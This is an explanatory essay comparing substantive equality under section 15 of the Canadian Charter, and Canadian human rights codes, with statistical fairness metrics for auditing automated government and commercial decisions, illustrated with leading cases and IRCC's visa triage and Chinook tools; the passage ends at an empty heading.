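# Substantive equality under the Canadian Charter as a template for auditing automated decisions

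## What formal and substantive equality mean, and what fairness metrics measure

The Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms is the part of Canada's constitution that protects individual rights against governments. Its equality guarantee, section 15, covers statutes, regulations, policies, programs and the acts of officials, so it applies to decisions that public bodies make with the help of software. An automated decision system is software that makes, recommends or sorts decisions about people, with or without human sign-off. It may rank job applicants, pick out benefit claims for investigation or estimate how likely a prisoner is to reoffend. Developers and auditors usually look for discrimination in these systems with fairness metrics, which are statistics that compare a model's outputs or errors between groups. Canadian courts look instead at what a rule does to the people subject to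 it, given the position they are already in, and do not define discrimination by any statistic. Can a model pass its fairness tests and still discriminate under Canadian law?

### The words of section 15

Section 15(1) makes every individual "equal before and under the law" and adds a right to "the equal protection and equal benefit of the law without discrimination". These phrases contain four guarantees, each relevant to a different part of an automated system. The provision took effect in 1985, three years after the Charter became law. Mason and Butler (2024) explain in *Section 15 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms* that the delay gave governments time to make their legislation comply.

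Discrimination in this sense always concerns a protected ground. The subsection lists race, national or ethnic origin, colour, religion, sex, age, and mental or physical disability. Courts may add "analogous" grounds, which are characteristics that people cannot change, or could change only with unacceptable harm to their identity. According to the Department of Justice Canada's *Section 15*, the Supreme Court has added non-citizenship, marital status, sexual orientation, living off reserve as a member of an Indian band and, in 2024, non-resident status in a self-governing Indigenous community. It has rejected province of residence, and lower courts have generally rejected poverty. An analyst can compare error rates between any two groups, such as tenants and homeowners, but a gap raises a section 15 issue only if someone can tie it to a listed or analogous ground.

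The guarantee also has limits. Section 15(2) permits programs meant to improve the conditions of disadvantaged groups, and section 1 lets a government defend an infringement as a reasonable limit. A legislature can invoke an override clause to shield a statute from challenge. In November 2026, a majority of the Supreme Court of Canada held in *English Montreal School Board v. Quebec (Attorney General)* that Quebec had validly used that power when it enacted Bill 21, its secularism law.

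### Formal equality and its rejection in *Andrews*

Formal equality means treating people alike when they are alike in the respects a rule names, whatever the result. Lawyers call the corresponding test the "similarly situated" test. It requires similar treatment for people in similar positions, but allows different treatment when their positions differ. Canadian courts applied this test under the Canadian Bill of Rights, a federal statute of 1960.

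*Bliss v. Attorney General of Canada* (1979) did more than any other case to discredit the method. The claimant could not draw unemployment benefits because she was pregnant, and she argued that this was sex discrimination. The Supreme Court dismissed the claim because the statute treated all pregnant people alike. The Court accepted that if the statute set them apart from other unemployed people, it did so "because they are pregnant and not because they are women". The Department of Justice Canada notes that the Court expressly disavowed that statement ten years later.

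The Supreme Court of Canada decided its first case under section 15 of the Charter, *Andrews v. Law Society of British Columbia*, in 1989. Mark Andrews, a British subject and permanent resident of Canada, met every requirement for admission to the practice of law in British Columbia except citizenship. He won in the province's Court of Appeal, which applied the "similarly situated" test, according to a Government of Canada summary of the case. The Supreme Court upheld the result but rejected the reasoning, so its objection to the test cannot have been that the test always favours the government.

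Justice McIntyre wrote the passage on equality that later courts have followed, although he dissented on the outcome. He agreed that the citizenship rule infringed section 15 but would have upheld it as justified. He objected that the test leaves out "any consideration of the nature of the law". People are alike only in some particular respect, and under a formal test the rule itself can determine which respect counts. A statute that excludes every member of a group treats all its members the same, and so passes. Mason and Butler report that McIntyre called the approach "seriously deficient" and argued that it could have justified the Nuremberg laws, or the racial segregation that the United States Supreme Court upheld in *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896).

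A more careful version of the older test treats people as similarly situated when they are alike with respect to the law's purpose, not merely when they fall into the same category within the law. This would have helped the claimant in *Bliss*, who could have argued that a pregnant woman without work needs an income as much as anyone else without work. It is much less help with McIntyre's harsher examples. If a law's purpose is to degrade a group, a classification that singles out the group fits that purpose perfectly, so one still has to judge the purpose and the effects. Lawyers debated how much had changed. Shortly after the decision, the Ontario Court of Appeal remarked that section 15(1) "has just put on a new set of clothes". Elliott responded to the remark in the subtitle of *Comment on Andrews v. Law Society of British Columbia and Section 15(1)*, questioning whether these were the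 emperor's new clothes.

McIntyre replaced the formal test with what is now called substantive equality, though the Court did not use the term until 1997. It means judging a rule by its actual effect on groups, given their circumstances and existing disadvantage. Under his definition, a distinction is discriminatory if it is based on personal characteristics and either imposes burdens on some people that others do not bear or withholds advantages that others enjoy. Discrimination does not have to be intentional. In the United States, by contrast, a claimant under the constitution's equal protection clause must prove discriminatory intent. This difference has some practical importance for software, because software has no intent to prove.

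### The same care for everyone: *Eldridge*

The rule in *Andrews* named the group it excluded, but substantive equality matters more when a rule names no group. The clearest example is the Supreme Court of Canada's *Eldridge v. British Columbia (Attorney General)* (1997). Robin Eldridge and John and Linda Warren, all deaf from birth, preferred to communicate in sign language. British Columbia funded hospital services under one statute and doctors' services under another, but neither program paid for interpreters. Formally, deaf and hearing residents had the same right to free medical services. The claimants said that without interpreters they ran a greater risk of misdiagnosis and ineffective treatment. The Court used Linda Warren's experience during the premature birth of her twin daughters to illustrate how acute that risk becomes in an emergency.

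The claimants lost in the lower courts, on a careful formal-equality argument. Before public health insurance, all patients paid their own doctors, and deaf patients who needed an interpreter paid for that too. The insurance scheme then covered the doctor's bill for deaf and hearing patients equally. It covered "ancillary" services, such as interpretation and transport to the hospital, for nobody. Deaf patients were still worse off, but on this argument the inequality existed before the scheme and independently of anything the province had provided.

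The Supreme Court of Canada granted that this reasoning had "a certain formal, logical coherence" but rejected it as a mistake about what medical care is. A doctor who cannot talk with a patient cannot take a history, explain a treatment or disclose its risks. Hearing patients get communication free with every appointment, while deaf patients had to pay for it in a system meant to make ability to pay irrelevant. If communication is part of medical care, the two groups were not receiving the same care.

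The province and its supporters also argued, more broadly, that a government need not relieve disadvantages it did not cause. The Court called this a "thin and impoverished vision" of section 15(1) and held that once a government provides a benefit, it must do so without discrimination, which will sometimes require positive steps. The Court left open whether the Charter ever obliges a government to act against general inequality, but its later decisions hold that section 15 imposes no such general duty.

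Lawyers call this kind of discrimination adverse impact, or adverse effects, discrimination. It occurs when a neutral rule places a disproportionate burden on a group defined by a protected ground. The Court had first dealt with it in a 1985 employment case, where a rule that all staff be available on Friday evenings and Saturdays burdened employees who kept a Saturday Sabbath. In *Eldridge*, the neutral rule failed to deliver a benefit rather than adding a burden, but the Court treated the two alike.

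A count of admissions, appointments and bills in British Columbia's hospitals could have shown no difference between deaf and hearing patients. The difference was in whether patients understood their doctors, which such a count doesn't measure. The Court's standard was "effective communication" rather than another number. That standard depends on things like how complex and important the information is, and the Court accepted that not every appointment would need an interpreter.

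### The two-step test

Courts now apply a two-step test, which the Supreme Court of Canada restated in *Quebec (Attorney General) v. Kanyinda* (2026). The claimant must first show that the law or state action "creates a distinction based on listed or analogous grounds", either on its face or in its impact. The claimant must then show that it imposes a burden or denies a benefit in a way that "has the effect of reinforcing, perpetuating, or exacerbating disadvantage". A rule that treats two groups differently without deepening anyone's disadvantage is therefore not an infringement. In *Eldridge*, the lack of interpreters created a distinction in its impact because it left only deaf patients without a means of communication that everyone else had. It reinforced disadvantage because deaf people already lived in a society organized, in the Court's words, "as though everyone can hear". If the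 claimant proves both steps, the government must justify the infringement.

### Predictions and outcomes

Fairness metrics start from far fewer facts. A typical model gives each person a score, often an estimated probability that some outcome will occur. Someone sets a threshold, and the system flags everyone who scores above it. An analyst then checks the flags against recorded outcomes, which may differ from what actually happened.

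In an invented example, an agency wants a model to flag income-support files that contain an overpayment. Staff check 1,000 files by hand in a trial, whether or not the model flagged them, and sort them as follows.

| | Overpayment recorded | No overpayment recorded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 150 (true positives) | 100 (false positives) | 250 |
| Not flagged | 50 (false negatives) | 700 (true negatives) | 750 |
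| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

"Positive" here means only that the model flagged the file. The table yields four rates, and they differ mainly in which group of people is the denominator.

The base rate is the share of the whole group recorded as having the outcome, here 200 out of 1,000, or 20 percent. It describes the people, or the records about them, and does not depend on the model.

The true positive rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the model flags, here 150 out of 200, or 75 percent. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the model flags, here 100 out of 800, or 12.5 percent.

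Precision starts from the flags instead. Of the 250 flagged files, 150 do contain an overpayment, so precision is 60 percent.

The last two figures are easy to confuse and can leave very different impressions. The 100 people the model flagged by mistake are one in eight of those with nothing wrong in their files, and two in five of those it flagged. An official deciding whether the flags are worth following up will care about the two in five, while a recipient with a clean file who wants to know the chance of an unwarranted investigation will care about the one in eight.

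Whether false positives or false negatives do the harm depends on what a flag leads to. If a flag triggers an investigation, false positives harm the people who are wrongly investigated. If a flag gets an applicant a job interview, false negatives harm the people who would have done the job well but weren't interviewed.

These metrics all depend on the label, the recorded outcome that developers train a model to predict and test it against. If staff overlook some overpayments, or record honest mistakes by the agency as overpayments to the recipient, some true positives will be counted as false positives, or the reverse, even though the model hasn't changed. Outside a trial, agencies seldom investigate files that nobody flagged, so the second row of the table is often mostly guesswork, and so are the base rate and the true positive rate, which depend on it.

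### Six definitions of fairness

For the group metrics, an auditor makes the same table for each group and compares the rates. In the formulas below, A is the group a person belongs to, and a and b are the two groups being compared. Y is the label, equal to 1 if the record shows the outcome. Ŷ is the system's decision, equal to 1 if it flags the person. S is the score the decision is based on. P is a share of people, and the vertical bar means "among those with".

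Demographic parity requires equal rates of a given decision in each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

If the agency flags 25 percent of women's files, it must flag 25 percent of men's files. This comparison doesn't use the label, so an auditor can make it without knowing whether any flag was correct.

Equalized odds brings the label in. It requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates:

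P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 1 and for y = 0

Among people whose files contain an overpayment, women and men must have the same chance of being flagged, and the same must hold among people whose files do not. In the example, both sexes would have a 75 percent chance of being flagged if their files contain an overpayment and a 12.5 percent chance if they do not.

Predictive parity is equal precision:

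P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = b)

Flags must be correct equally often for every group. If six in ten flagged women were overpaid, six in ten flagged men must have been overpaid too.

Calibration makes a similar demand of the score, before anyone has applied a threshold:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = b) = s, for every score s

Calibration requires that three in ten of the women who receive a score of 0.3 have the outcome, and three in ten of the men with that score. Some writers require only that women and men with the same score have the outcome at the same rate, even if that rate differs from the score.

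Samples almost never satisfy any of these equations exactly, so auditors report the difference or ratio between the groups and have to decide how large a gap to tolerate. A model that satisfies one equation may fail another.

Individual fairness drops the groups and compares people two at a time. It requires the system to treat similar people similarly:

For any two people x and x′: |S(x) − S(x′)| ≤ L × d(x, x′)

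Here d measures how far apart the two people are in the respects relevant to the task, and L is a constant that sets how strict the rule is. The gap between their scores may not exceed L times d, so two applicants with nearly the same qualifications should get nearly the same score. The formula does not define d, so somebody has to decide which differences between people count and how much. The same pair of scores can pass under one choice of d and fail under another.

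Unawareness, the simplest of the six, means leaving out the protected characteristic:

Ŷ = f(X), where X does not include A

Under unawareness, the model f uses only the other information X, so two people whose files differ only in sex or race get the same decision. This is a rule about inputs rather than a statistic, and an auditor can verify it from the list of variables alone. However, a postal code, a first name or a gap in an employment history can carry much of the removed information, and a model will use it if it helps predict the label. If an agency keeps no record of group membership, perhaps to honour unawareness, its auditor also lacks the data needed to compute the four group metrics.

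## Matching the four guarantees of section 15 to the parts of an automated system

The four guarantees in section 15 (equality before the law, equality under the law, equal protection and equal benefit) cover different things, as the fairness metrics do, so one can try to pair each guarantee with a metric. The drafting history gives this idea some support. The federal government added "under the law" and "equal benefit" late because the Supreme Court of Canada had read the older wording as covering little more than how officials apply a law.

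### *Lavell* and the content of a rule

The Canadian Bill of Rights guaranteed "equality before the law and the protection of the law". In the Supreme Court of Canada's *Lavell v. Canada (Attorney General)* (1973), Jeannette Lavell and Yvonne Bédard, two First Nations women, used that guarantee to challenge the Indian Act, the federal statute that defines who has Indian status. Under section 12(1)(b), a woman who married a man without status lost her own. A man who married a woman without status kept his, and his wife gained it. The registrar struck Lavell's name from the register after her marriage. Bédard had separated from her husband and returned with two children to the Six Nations reserve, to live in a house her mother had left her. The band council told her to dispose of the house and leave.

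The women lost five to four. Justice Ritchie, writing for four of the majority, took the meaning of "equality before the law" from A. V. Dicey, a nineteenth-century constitutional lawyer who used it to mean that officials and ordinary citizens answer to the same law in the same courts. On that reading, the Bill of Rights guaranteed "equality in the administration or application of the law". Lavell and Bédard objected to the content of section 12(1)(b), but a registrar satisfied the guarantee by applying the section faithfully to every woman in their position. The dissenters replied that the majority had skipped words in the same section of the Bill, which declared these rights "without discrimination by reason of" sex, among other grounds.

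Ritchie also had to distinguish *R. v. Drybones*, an earlier case in which the Court had refused to enforce a provision of the same Act that made it an offence for an Indian to be intoxicated off a reserve. He held that enforcing that offence necessarily treated a racial group unequally before the courts, whereas the status rule was part of the internal regulation of life on reserves. Justice Abbott, in dissent, saw no way to distinguish the cases.

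### *Bliss* and the denial of a benefit

Stella Bliss started a job in September 1975 and soon learned she was pregnant. Her employer fired her over the pregnancy, took her back after she complained to the provincial human rights commission, and fired her again four days before she gave birth. She then applied for ordinary unemployment benefits. Pal and Morton (1986) report in *Bliss v. Attorney General of Canada* that the Unemployment Insurance Commission agreed she was able and available to work but treated her claim as one for maternity benefits and refused it.

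Maternity benefits had an extra condition, known as the "magic ten", which required a woman to have ten weeks of insured work within a particular 20-week period around the time of conception. Legislators intended it to exclude women who took a job while already pregnant in order to collect benefits. Section 46 of the Unemployment Insurance Act also denied ordinary benefits to women who failed the condition, from eight weeks before the birth to six weeks after it. Bliss had enough insured work for ordinary benefits, but fewer than ten weeks of it fell within the 20-week period.

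An umpire ruled in her favour, but the Federal Court of Appeal reversed the ruling. The Supreme Court of Canada unanimously dismissed her appeal in *Bliss v. Attorney General of Canada* (1978, reported 1979), applying the definition from *Lavell*. Ritchie conceded that section 46 affected women and men unequally, but attributed this to nature rather than the legislation. He also distinguished laws that penalize one section of the population, as in *Drybones*, from laws that give "additional benefits to one class of women" and set conditions for them. On this view, a legislature had more freedom when it distributed benefits than when it imposed penalties.

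### How the wording changed

The federal government's October 1980 draft offered only equality before the law and equal protection of the law, much as the Bill of Rights had. Women's organizations attacked it before a parliamentary committee. Lynn McDonald, president of the National Action Committee on the Status of Women, cited *Bliss* and said courts had taken "equality before the law" to mean only equality in how a law is applied. The Canadian Advisory Council on the Status of Women proposed adding "benefit" and changing the section's title from "Non-Discrimination Rights" to "Equality Rights".

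Jean Chrétien, the justice minister, accepted most of this in January 1981. Pal and Morton connect each addition to a case. "Under the law" was meant to cover laws whose content treats men and women differently, such as the Indian Act, and "equal benefit" was aimed partly at discrimination in unemployment benefits.

In *Equality before the Charter*, constitutional law scholar Carissima Mathen (2022) calls the usual account of the Bill of Rights and the Charter incomplete. In that account, the Bill of Rights offered formal equality and the Charter replaced it with something better. The Department of Justice Canada, for example, describes the Court's earlier approach as "decontextualized and formal". Mathen finds a more complex idea of "equality before the law" in the older cases. She argues that its demand for identical standards and equal treatment is still necessary, and that courts and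 critics have drawn too strict a line between formal and substantive equality.

*Drybones* supports her, since the Court rejected a racial law because of its content, and so do the four dissents in *Lavell*. Bourque, who studied four of the Bill of Rights judgments in the 1970s, found judges wavering between an egalitarian idea of equality before the law and one that equated it with the rule of law. By then the Court had adopted the rule-of-law idea, and Bliss lost because of it, so the usual story is right about where the cases ended up.

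*Lavell* is also an awkward example of formal equality. The status rule openly treated women worse than men who had done the same thing, so a requirement of identical standards for both sexes would have struck it down. Ritchie applied a narrower test, comparing only how officials and courts applied the law. An auditor who skips the check for identical standards because it is "merely formal" could miss the most obvious kind of discrimination.

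### Reading the guarantees as parts of a system

**Equality before the law** corresponds to consistent application. Software runs the same code on every file, so inconsistency tends to come from what staff do before and after it runs. In the invented agency that looks for overpayments, staff in one office might override flags freely while staff in another never do, or caseworkers might record more detail about some recipients than others. The closest metric is individual fairness, which requires similar scores for similar people, but it doesn't cover what staff do with the scores. A program that applied section 12(1)(b) would also pass if the people using the metric counted sex as a relevant difference.

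**Equality under the law** corresponds to the content of the rule, which in a model means the target, the features and the threshold. In the "magic ten" rule, the target was women who had taken work in order to collect maternity benefits, the feature was insured work within a fixed 20 weeks, and the threshold was ten weeks. Bliss didn't know she was pregnant when she took the job, but she fell below the threshold, so the rule excluded a woman it was not aimed at. An auditor can ask whether a model's target is what the agency cares about, whether the features measure it, and why the threshold is set where it is.

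Unawareness comes closest here because it is the only one of the six definitions that concerns the rule itself. It would have flagged section 12(1)(b), which mentions sex, but not a rule that mentions only pregnancy. The reasoning in *Bliss* was that the statute treated the claimant differently as a pregnant person and not as a woman, which is much like defending a system on the ground that it does not use sex. The metric also does not examine the target or the threshold.

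Removing a feature can make matters worse. *Towards Substantive Conceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich, 2022) discusses field studies of American rules that stopped employers from asking about criminal records on application forms. Without individual answers, employers guessed who had a record from group membership, which disadvantaged young Black men with no record.

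**Equal protection** corresponds to protection from harm. Equalized odds comes closest because it covers both false positives and false negatives, either of which can cause harm, but it doesn't account for how severe the harm from each error is. A wrongly flagged recipient with savings may only have to spend an afternoon on paperwork, while one without savings may be unable to pay rent because the agency suspends payments during the investigation.

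The rates also describe a single run of the model. Suppose the model satisfies equalized odds at every screening and wrongly flags 12.5 percent of clean files in both of two groups, but the agency screens one group once a year and the other four times. If the screenings are independent, the yearly chance of at least one wrongful flag is 12.5 percent in the first group and about 41 percent in the second.

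**Equal benefit** corresponds to how a system distributes gains. The closest metric is demographic parity applied to favourable decisions, but it counts approvals without measuring their worth. In *Eldridge*, deaf patients had the same access to appointments as everyone else but got less from them. The metric also covers only people who applied, so it misses those whom the eligibility rules discouraged from applying. It also ignores differences in need. If one group has twice as many people who qualify for a disability benefit, equal approval rates would mean refusing many of them.

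| Guarantee | Part of the system | Closest metric | What the metric leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality before the law | Consistent application, including data entry and overrides by staff | Individual fairness | What staff do with the score; whether the rule is a fair one |
| Equality under the law | Content of the rule: target, features, threshold | Unawareness | Target and threshold; features that stand in for a protected ground |
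| Equal protection of the law | Harm from errors | Equalized odds | How serious each error is; how often people face the system; errors in the label |
| Equal benefit of the law | Distribution of gains | Demographic parity | What the benefit is worth to those who get it; differences in need; people who never applied |

### Where the mapping breaks down

No court works through a table like this. In *The Charter of Rights and Freedoms*, a paper for Canada's Parliament, Dunkley (1986) left open whether section 15 held one right or four, and thought the wording would encourage a comprehensive interpretation either way. She thought it mattered more in practice whether "equal before and under the law" was a separate right, because if it was, people could bring claims without showing discrimination on any prohibited ground.

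The two-step test rules out such a claim because it requires a distinction on a protected ground whichever guarantee the claimant invokes. Step two covers both harms and benefits, so the test has no separate branch for either.

The rows also overlap. Section 46 was unequal in its content and denied a benefit, so *Bliss* belongs in two of them. The drafters saw the status rule in *Lavell* as a problem of content, but Bédard might have described it as the loss of a home. Families may also differ on whether a flag that brings a social worker to the door is help or a threat. An auditor who treated the rows as four separate legal tests would count some problems twice and argue over where to put others.

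Popular summaries of section 15 make a different error by giving each guarantee its own definition. Some wrongly say that equality under the law means the same result for everyone, or that substantive equality requires a law to have an equal impact. The Court has said that equality does not necessarily mean identical treatment, and unequal results infringe section 15 only if the claimant also proves step two. A gap in demographic parity is therefore evidence to weigh, and closing the gap does not prove that a system is lawful.

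The four-part reading is still useful as a checklist for coverage. If an agency answers a complaint about its model by saying that the software treats every file the same way, it is giving Ritchie's answer in *Lavell*, which may be true but irrelevant to the complaint. Going through the rows makes an auditor examine the choice of target and the value of the benefit, which none of the six metrics measures. The auditor then applies the two-step test once to all the findings, as a single account of what the system does to a group.

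### Metrics that preserve bias and metrics that transform it

In *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell sort the metrics differently, by considering a perfect classifier, which reproduces every label without error. A metric is "bias preserving" if such a classifier always satisfies it and "bias transforming" if the classifier can fail it. The paper uses "bias" to mean any systematic preference for one group in positive decisions, whether or not it is objectionable.

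In the notation used earlier, a perfect classifier makes Ŷ equal to Y for everyone. Equalized odds then holds automatically:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = 1 and P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a) = 0, for every group a

Predictive parity holds too, since every flag is correct, and so does calibration if the model gives a score of 1 to everyone with the outcome and 0 to everyone else. Demographic parity is different:

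P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Y = 1 | A = a)

The right-hand side is the group's base rate, so a perfect classifier satisfies demographic parity only if the base rates are equal.

Suppose that managers at a company used to hire 30 percent of male applicants and 15 percent of equally qualified female applicants. A developer trains a model on those decisions, and it reproduces them exactly, recommending 30 percent of the men and 15 percent of the women. Its true positive rate is 100 percent for both sexes and its false positive rate is zero, so it satisfies equalized odds. The metric does not detect the managers' preference for men because it measures errors against labels taken from the managers' own decisions.

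Wachter and colleagues apply the test to 20 metrics from a 2018 review. Eleven are bias preserving, including equalized odds, predictive parity and calibration. Seven are bias transforming, including demographic parity, individual fairness (two similar people may have different labels) and several metrics that rely on a causal model of how a protected characteristic affects the outcome. The other two, including unawareness, are bias preserving only if a model can predict perfectly without using the protected characteristic.

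Despite its name, a bias-transforming metric does not necessarily reduce bias, and its users still have to decide which differences between groups are acceptable. Wachter and colleagues give the example of a bank that enforces demographic parity in lending without further thought. The bank may lend to people who cannot repay because discrimination has kept their wages low, and so bankrupt more members of the group it meant to help. Wachter and colleagues recommend bias-preserving metrics for finding technical faults, and accept them for decisions where the true label is known exactly, as with a biopsy result. They object to relying on such a metric to call decisions fair where past decisions were unequal and nobody has justified the inequality.

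Arif Khan and colleagues classify fairness metrics differently, using theories of equal opportunity from political philosophy. They class unawareness, calibration and predictive parity as formal, because these metrics reward people for the qualifications they already have. They call equalized odds "formal-plus" because it can correct for a test that underestimates one group, such as a college entrance test that underrates students who could not afford much preparation. They argue that a substantive approach would also consider whether people had fair chances to develop their abilities before the decision, and whether they will have such chances over a lifetime.

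Equalized odds clearly preserves bias under one scheme and improves on formal equality under the other, though it falls short of substantive equality under both. Much of the disagreement depends on what the label Y records. Equal error rates can expose a biased entrance test if Y records how well students actually did at college, but they carry forward earlier admissions officers' preferences if Y records whom those officers let in. An auditor therefore has to know where the labels came from before either classification is much help.

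### Does the division carry over to Canada?

The perfect-classifier test is mathematical and gives the same result in any country, but the legal conclusions that Wachter and colleagues draw from it depend on European Union law. They argue that EU law aims at substantive equality, and that some European courts measure indirect discrimination in a way that matches demographic parity. Once a claimant shows a presumptive case of indirect discrimination, the decision-maker must rebut it or justify the disparity. An organization that relies on a bias-preserving metric where it knows of unjustified inequality therefore risks giving the claimant evidence for such a case.

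Much of this sounds familiar in Canada, where courts also look at effects and do not require intent. The argument fits step two particularly well, because "perpetuating" an existing disadvantage can be enough at that step. A government therefore could not answer a claim merely by showing that its model is no more unequal than the officials it replaced.

Other parts transfer less easily. A disparity between groups may help a Canadian claimant at step one, but the claimant must still prove step two before the government has to justify anything. The claimant must also show that the system itself creates or contributes to the disproportionate impact. According to the Department of Justice Canada, evidence of a group's historic disadvantage does not establish that on its own. A model that passes equalized odds on unequal labels is a reason to investigate, and a Canadian court would want to know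 what the model contributed to the impact. The EU rules apply to private employers and service providers, whereas section 15 binds governments, and private bodies in Canada are covered by human rights codes.

Canadian law may give more room than EU law to attempts to close a gap. Wachter and colleagues describe EU law as allowing positive action with some restrictions. In Canada, once a claimant proves a distinction at step one, a government can invoke section 15(2), which expressly protects programs that help disadvantaged groups. If an agency set a different threshold for a disadvantaged group so that more people in that group received a benefit, it would be making a distinction on a protected ground. If the agency could show that the adjustment was part of such a program, the claim would end there.

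## Deciding which legal duty applies and what counts as the decision

Before applying the two-step test, an auditor has to establish whose conduct is being judged and how much of the process around the software to examine. Both can change the result of the audit. A model that ranks files falls under section 15 when a provincial benefits office uses it, but only under a human rights code when a bank does. A system whose final decisions look harmless may still make one group wait much longer than another.

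### Who owes which duty

Section 15 binds only government, but that includes some bodies outside the civil service. In *Eldridge*, the Charter applied to hospitals because they were delivering a provincial medical program. In *McKinney v. University of Guelph* (1990), a majority of the Supreme Court of Canada found that universities are not part of government. A university that ranks applicants with software is therefore normally subject to its provincial human rights code instead. When a government department uses a private vendor's model to make decisions about people, the Charter still applies to the department.

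Human rights codes cover both public and private bodies. The Canadian Human Rights Act applies to federal departments and to federally regulated businesses such as banks and airlines. Provincial and territorial codes apply to most other employers, landlords and shops. As the Ontario Human Rights Commission wrote in *Informing Canada's renewed AI Strategy* (2025), these laws already apply to AI systems, and the developers, operators and owners of those systems are all expected to prevent discrimination.

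A government agency can therefore face claims of both kinds. The Department of Justice Canada notes that the section 15 framework does not apply directly to human rights statutes, though courts often borrow from one body of law when deciding cases under the other.

### The test in *Moore*

The Supreme Court of Canada set out the opening test under the codes in *Moore v. British Columbia (Education)* (2012). To make a prima facie case, meaning one that calls for an answer, a complainant must show that:

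1. they have a characteristic that the code protects from discrimination;
2. they experienced an adverse impact in an area the code covers, such as a job or a service;
3. the protected characteristic was a factor in the adverse impact.

The respondent can then try to justify its conduct as a bona fide requirement.

Unlike the section 15 test, this one has no separate step about reinforcing or worsening a group's disadvantage. The third element is also fairly easy for complainants to meet, because the characteristic need only be one factor among several. HR Law Canada's *Human rights law already covers AI-assisted HR decisions*, an article by employment lawyers, gives the example of an employee who works irregular hours because of childcare. If an employer counts those hours against the employee in deciding whom to dismiss, family status may be a factor in the dismissal even though nobody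 considered it. A model trained on attendance records could make family status a factor in the same way.

*Moore* concerned Jeffrey Moore, a student with severe dyslexia whose school district closed the centre that could have given him intensive help. The district's side wanted to define the service as special education, which would have meant comparing him with other special-needs students. The Court defined it as education generally and treated special education as his means of access to it. Under the narrower definition, a district could have cut help for every student with a disability and still treated them all equally. An auditor who defines an automated decision too narrowly can likewise miss a disadvantage shared by everyone in the comparison group.

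### Small harms and hidden prices

The *Moore* test can be very hard to meet for a person who sees only one output of an algorithm. Suppose an online shop uses personal data to estimate the most each customer would pay, and sets prices accordingly. A woman who suspects that the shop charges women more can easily meet the first element. The second element is adverse impact, and a tribunal may regard a difference of a few cents as too trivial to qualify. Men have lost complaints about "ladies' night" discounts, where real harm from paying a higher cover charge is difficult to show. Being refused credit, or offered it only on prohibitive terms, is much easier to recognize as harm.

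The third element is harder still. The customer sees only her own price. Prices may also change by the hour with demand, so she has no stable price to compare hers with. The shop will probably treat its algorithm and data as confidential. Even if she finds a man who paid less, the shop can say he bought at a quieter time.

An auditor with access to the shop's sales records is in a much better position. If the shop charges women an average of 40 cents more on 200,000 comparable sales, no customer loses much, but women together pay $80,000 extra. A tribunal might not add up these losses in a single person's complaint. The auditor should report the total anyway, because a practice can be discriminatory even when no one affected is likely to win a claim.

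### Four places to draw the boundary

The narrowest audit examines only the model's score, as a calibration test does. A broader audit also examines the threshold that determines who gets flagged. Choosing that threshold is usually a policy decision rather than a technical one.

A wider definition of the decision includes the person who signs off. Reviewers do not correct errors evenly, though organizations often cite human review as a safeguard. HR Law Canada describes "selective adherence", the tendency to accept a system's outputs when they match one's existing biases and reject them when they do not. A model's error rates could therefore be equal across groups before review and unequal after it. An auditor needs both sets of rates, which requires a record of the software's recommendations and the reviewer's decisions.

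The widest definition of the decision covers the whole process, including who applies and how long they wait. In 2019 the Ontario and federal human rights commissions raised concerns that Facebook's advertising platform let advertisers exclude people from seeing housing and job ads by age, sex or race. The people excluded would not appear in an employer's applicant data, so an audit of how the employer scored its applicants could find nothing wrong.

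Lawyers defending an employer may prefer to define the decision more narrowly. The HR Law Canada article advises employers to limit AI to the earlier stages of a decision, so they can show that the final human judgment was clearly separate from its output. This may help an employer explain why one finalist beat another. It is less reassuring to an applicant whom the software screened out at the first stage, because no human assessed that person.

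Substantive equality concerns actual effects, which is a reason to define the decision as broadly as possible, and a section 15 claimant can challenge a whole program rather than a single decision. An auditor will still want results for each stage, because a disparity between groups across the whole process does not show which stage to fix.

### Visa triage and Chinook

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), the federal immigration department, uses several tools on the same files, and commentators often confuse them. One sorts applications for visitor visas (formally, temporary resident visas). IRCC began using it for online applications from China and India in 2018. It extended the tool to all applications from outside Canada in January 2022 (IRCC, 2022).

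The triage system identifies routine applications, such as those from certain people whom Canada has approved to visit in the past ten years, and can automatically find these applicants eligible. An officer then checks admissibility, including security and criminal history, and makes the final decision. The system sorts the remaining files by complexity for officers to assess individually. It cannot refuse anyone or recommend a refusal. IRCC reported that officers could assess routine files 87 percent faster.

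The models combine rules written by officers with patterns drawn from data. Bellissimo Law Group, an immigration law firm, told members of Parliament that this was troubling because the data come from past decisions on applications, and racism and bias may have affected some of them. The ten-year rule raises the same worry without any machine learning. If officers used to refuse people of some national origins too readily, fewer people from those groups will have the earlier approval that now puts a file in the fast stream.

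Chinook, the better-known tool, is a spreadsheet program that IRCC developed in 2018. It displays information from the department's case management system in columns so that officers can read it quickly. Officers review applications in one module and record decisions in another, where they can choose from ready-made reasons for refusal. IRCC maintains that Chinook uses no AI and neither makes nor recommends decisions.

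Chinook can display risk indicators and keywords. According to IRCC's *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2024), experienced officers create these, not the software. Some are favourable, such as a keyword for people who need a quick answer because they are attending a wedding. IRCC withholds the keywords connected with investigations, arguing that disclosure could encourage fraud.

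Some indicators can come from a third tool, the Integrity Trends Analysis Tool, which IRCC launched in 2023. It searches past applications for patterns in cases where officers confirmed fraud or other misuse, and flags new applications that match them. A separate unit decides whether to investigate before anything reaches the officer handling the file. The label, confirmed misuse, is again the weak point, because if officers used to verify documents from one country more often than from another, they would have confirmed more fraud there even if the true rates were the same.

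An audit limited to software that makes or recommends decisions would cover the visa triage but not Chinook. Yet the applicant experiences the whole process as one decision, in which an officer may see a file that the triage classed as complex, in a layout arranged by Chinook, with an indicator that began as a pattern in old cases.

### What the impact assessment states

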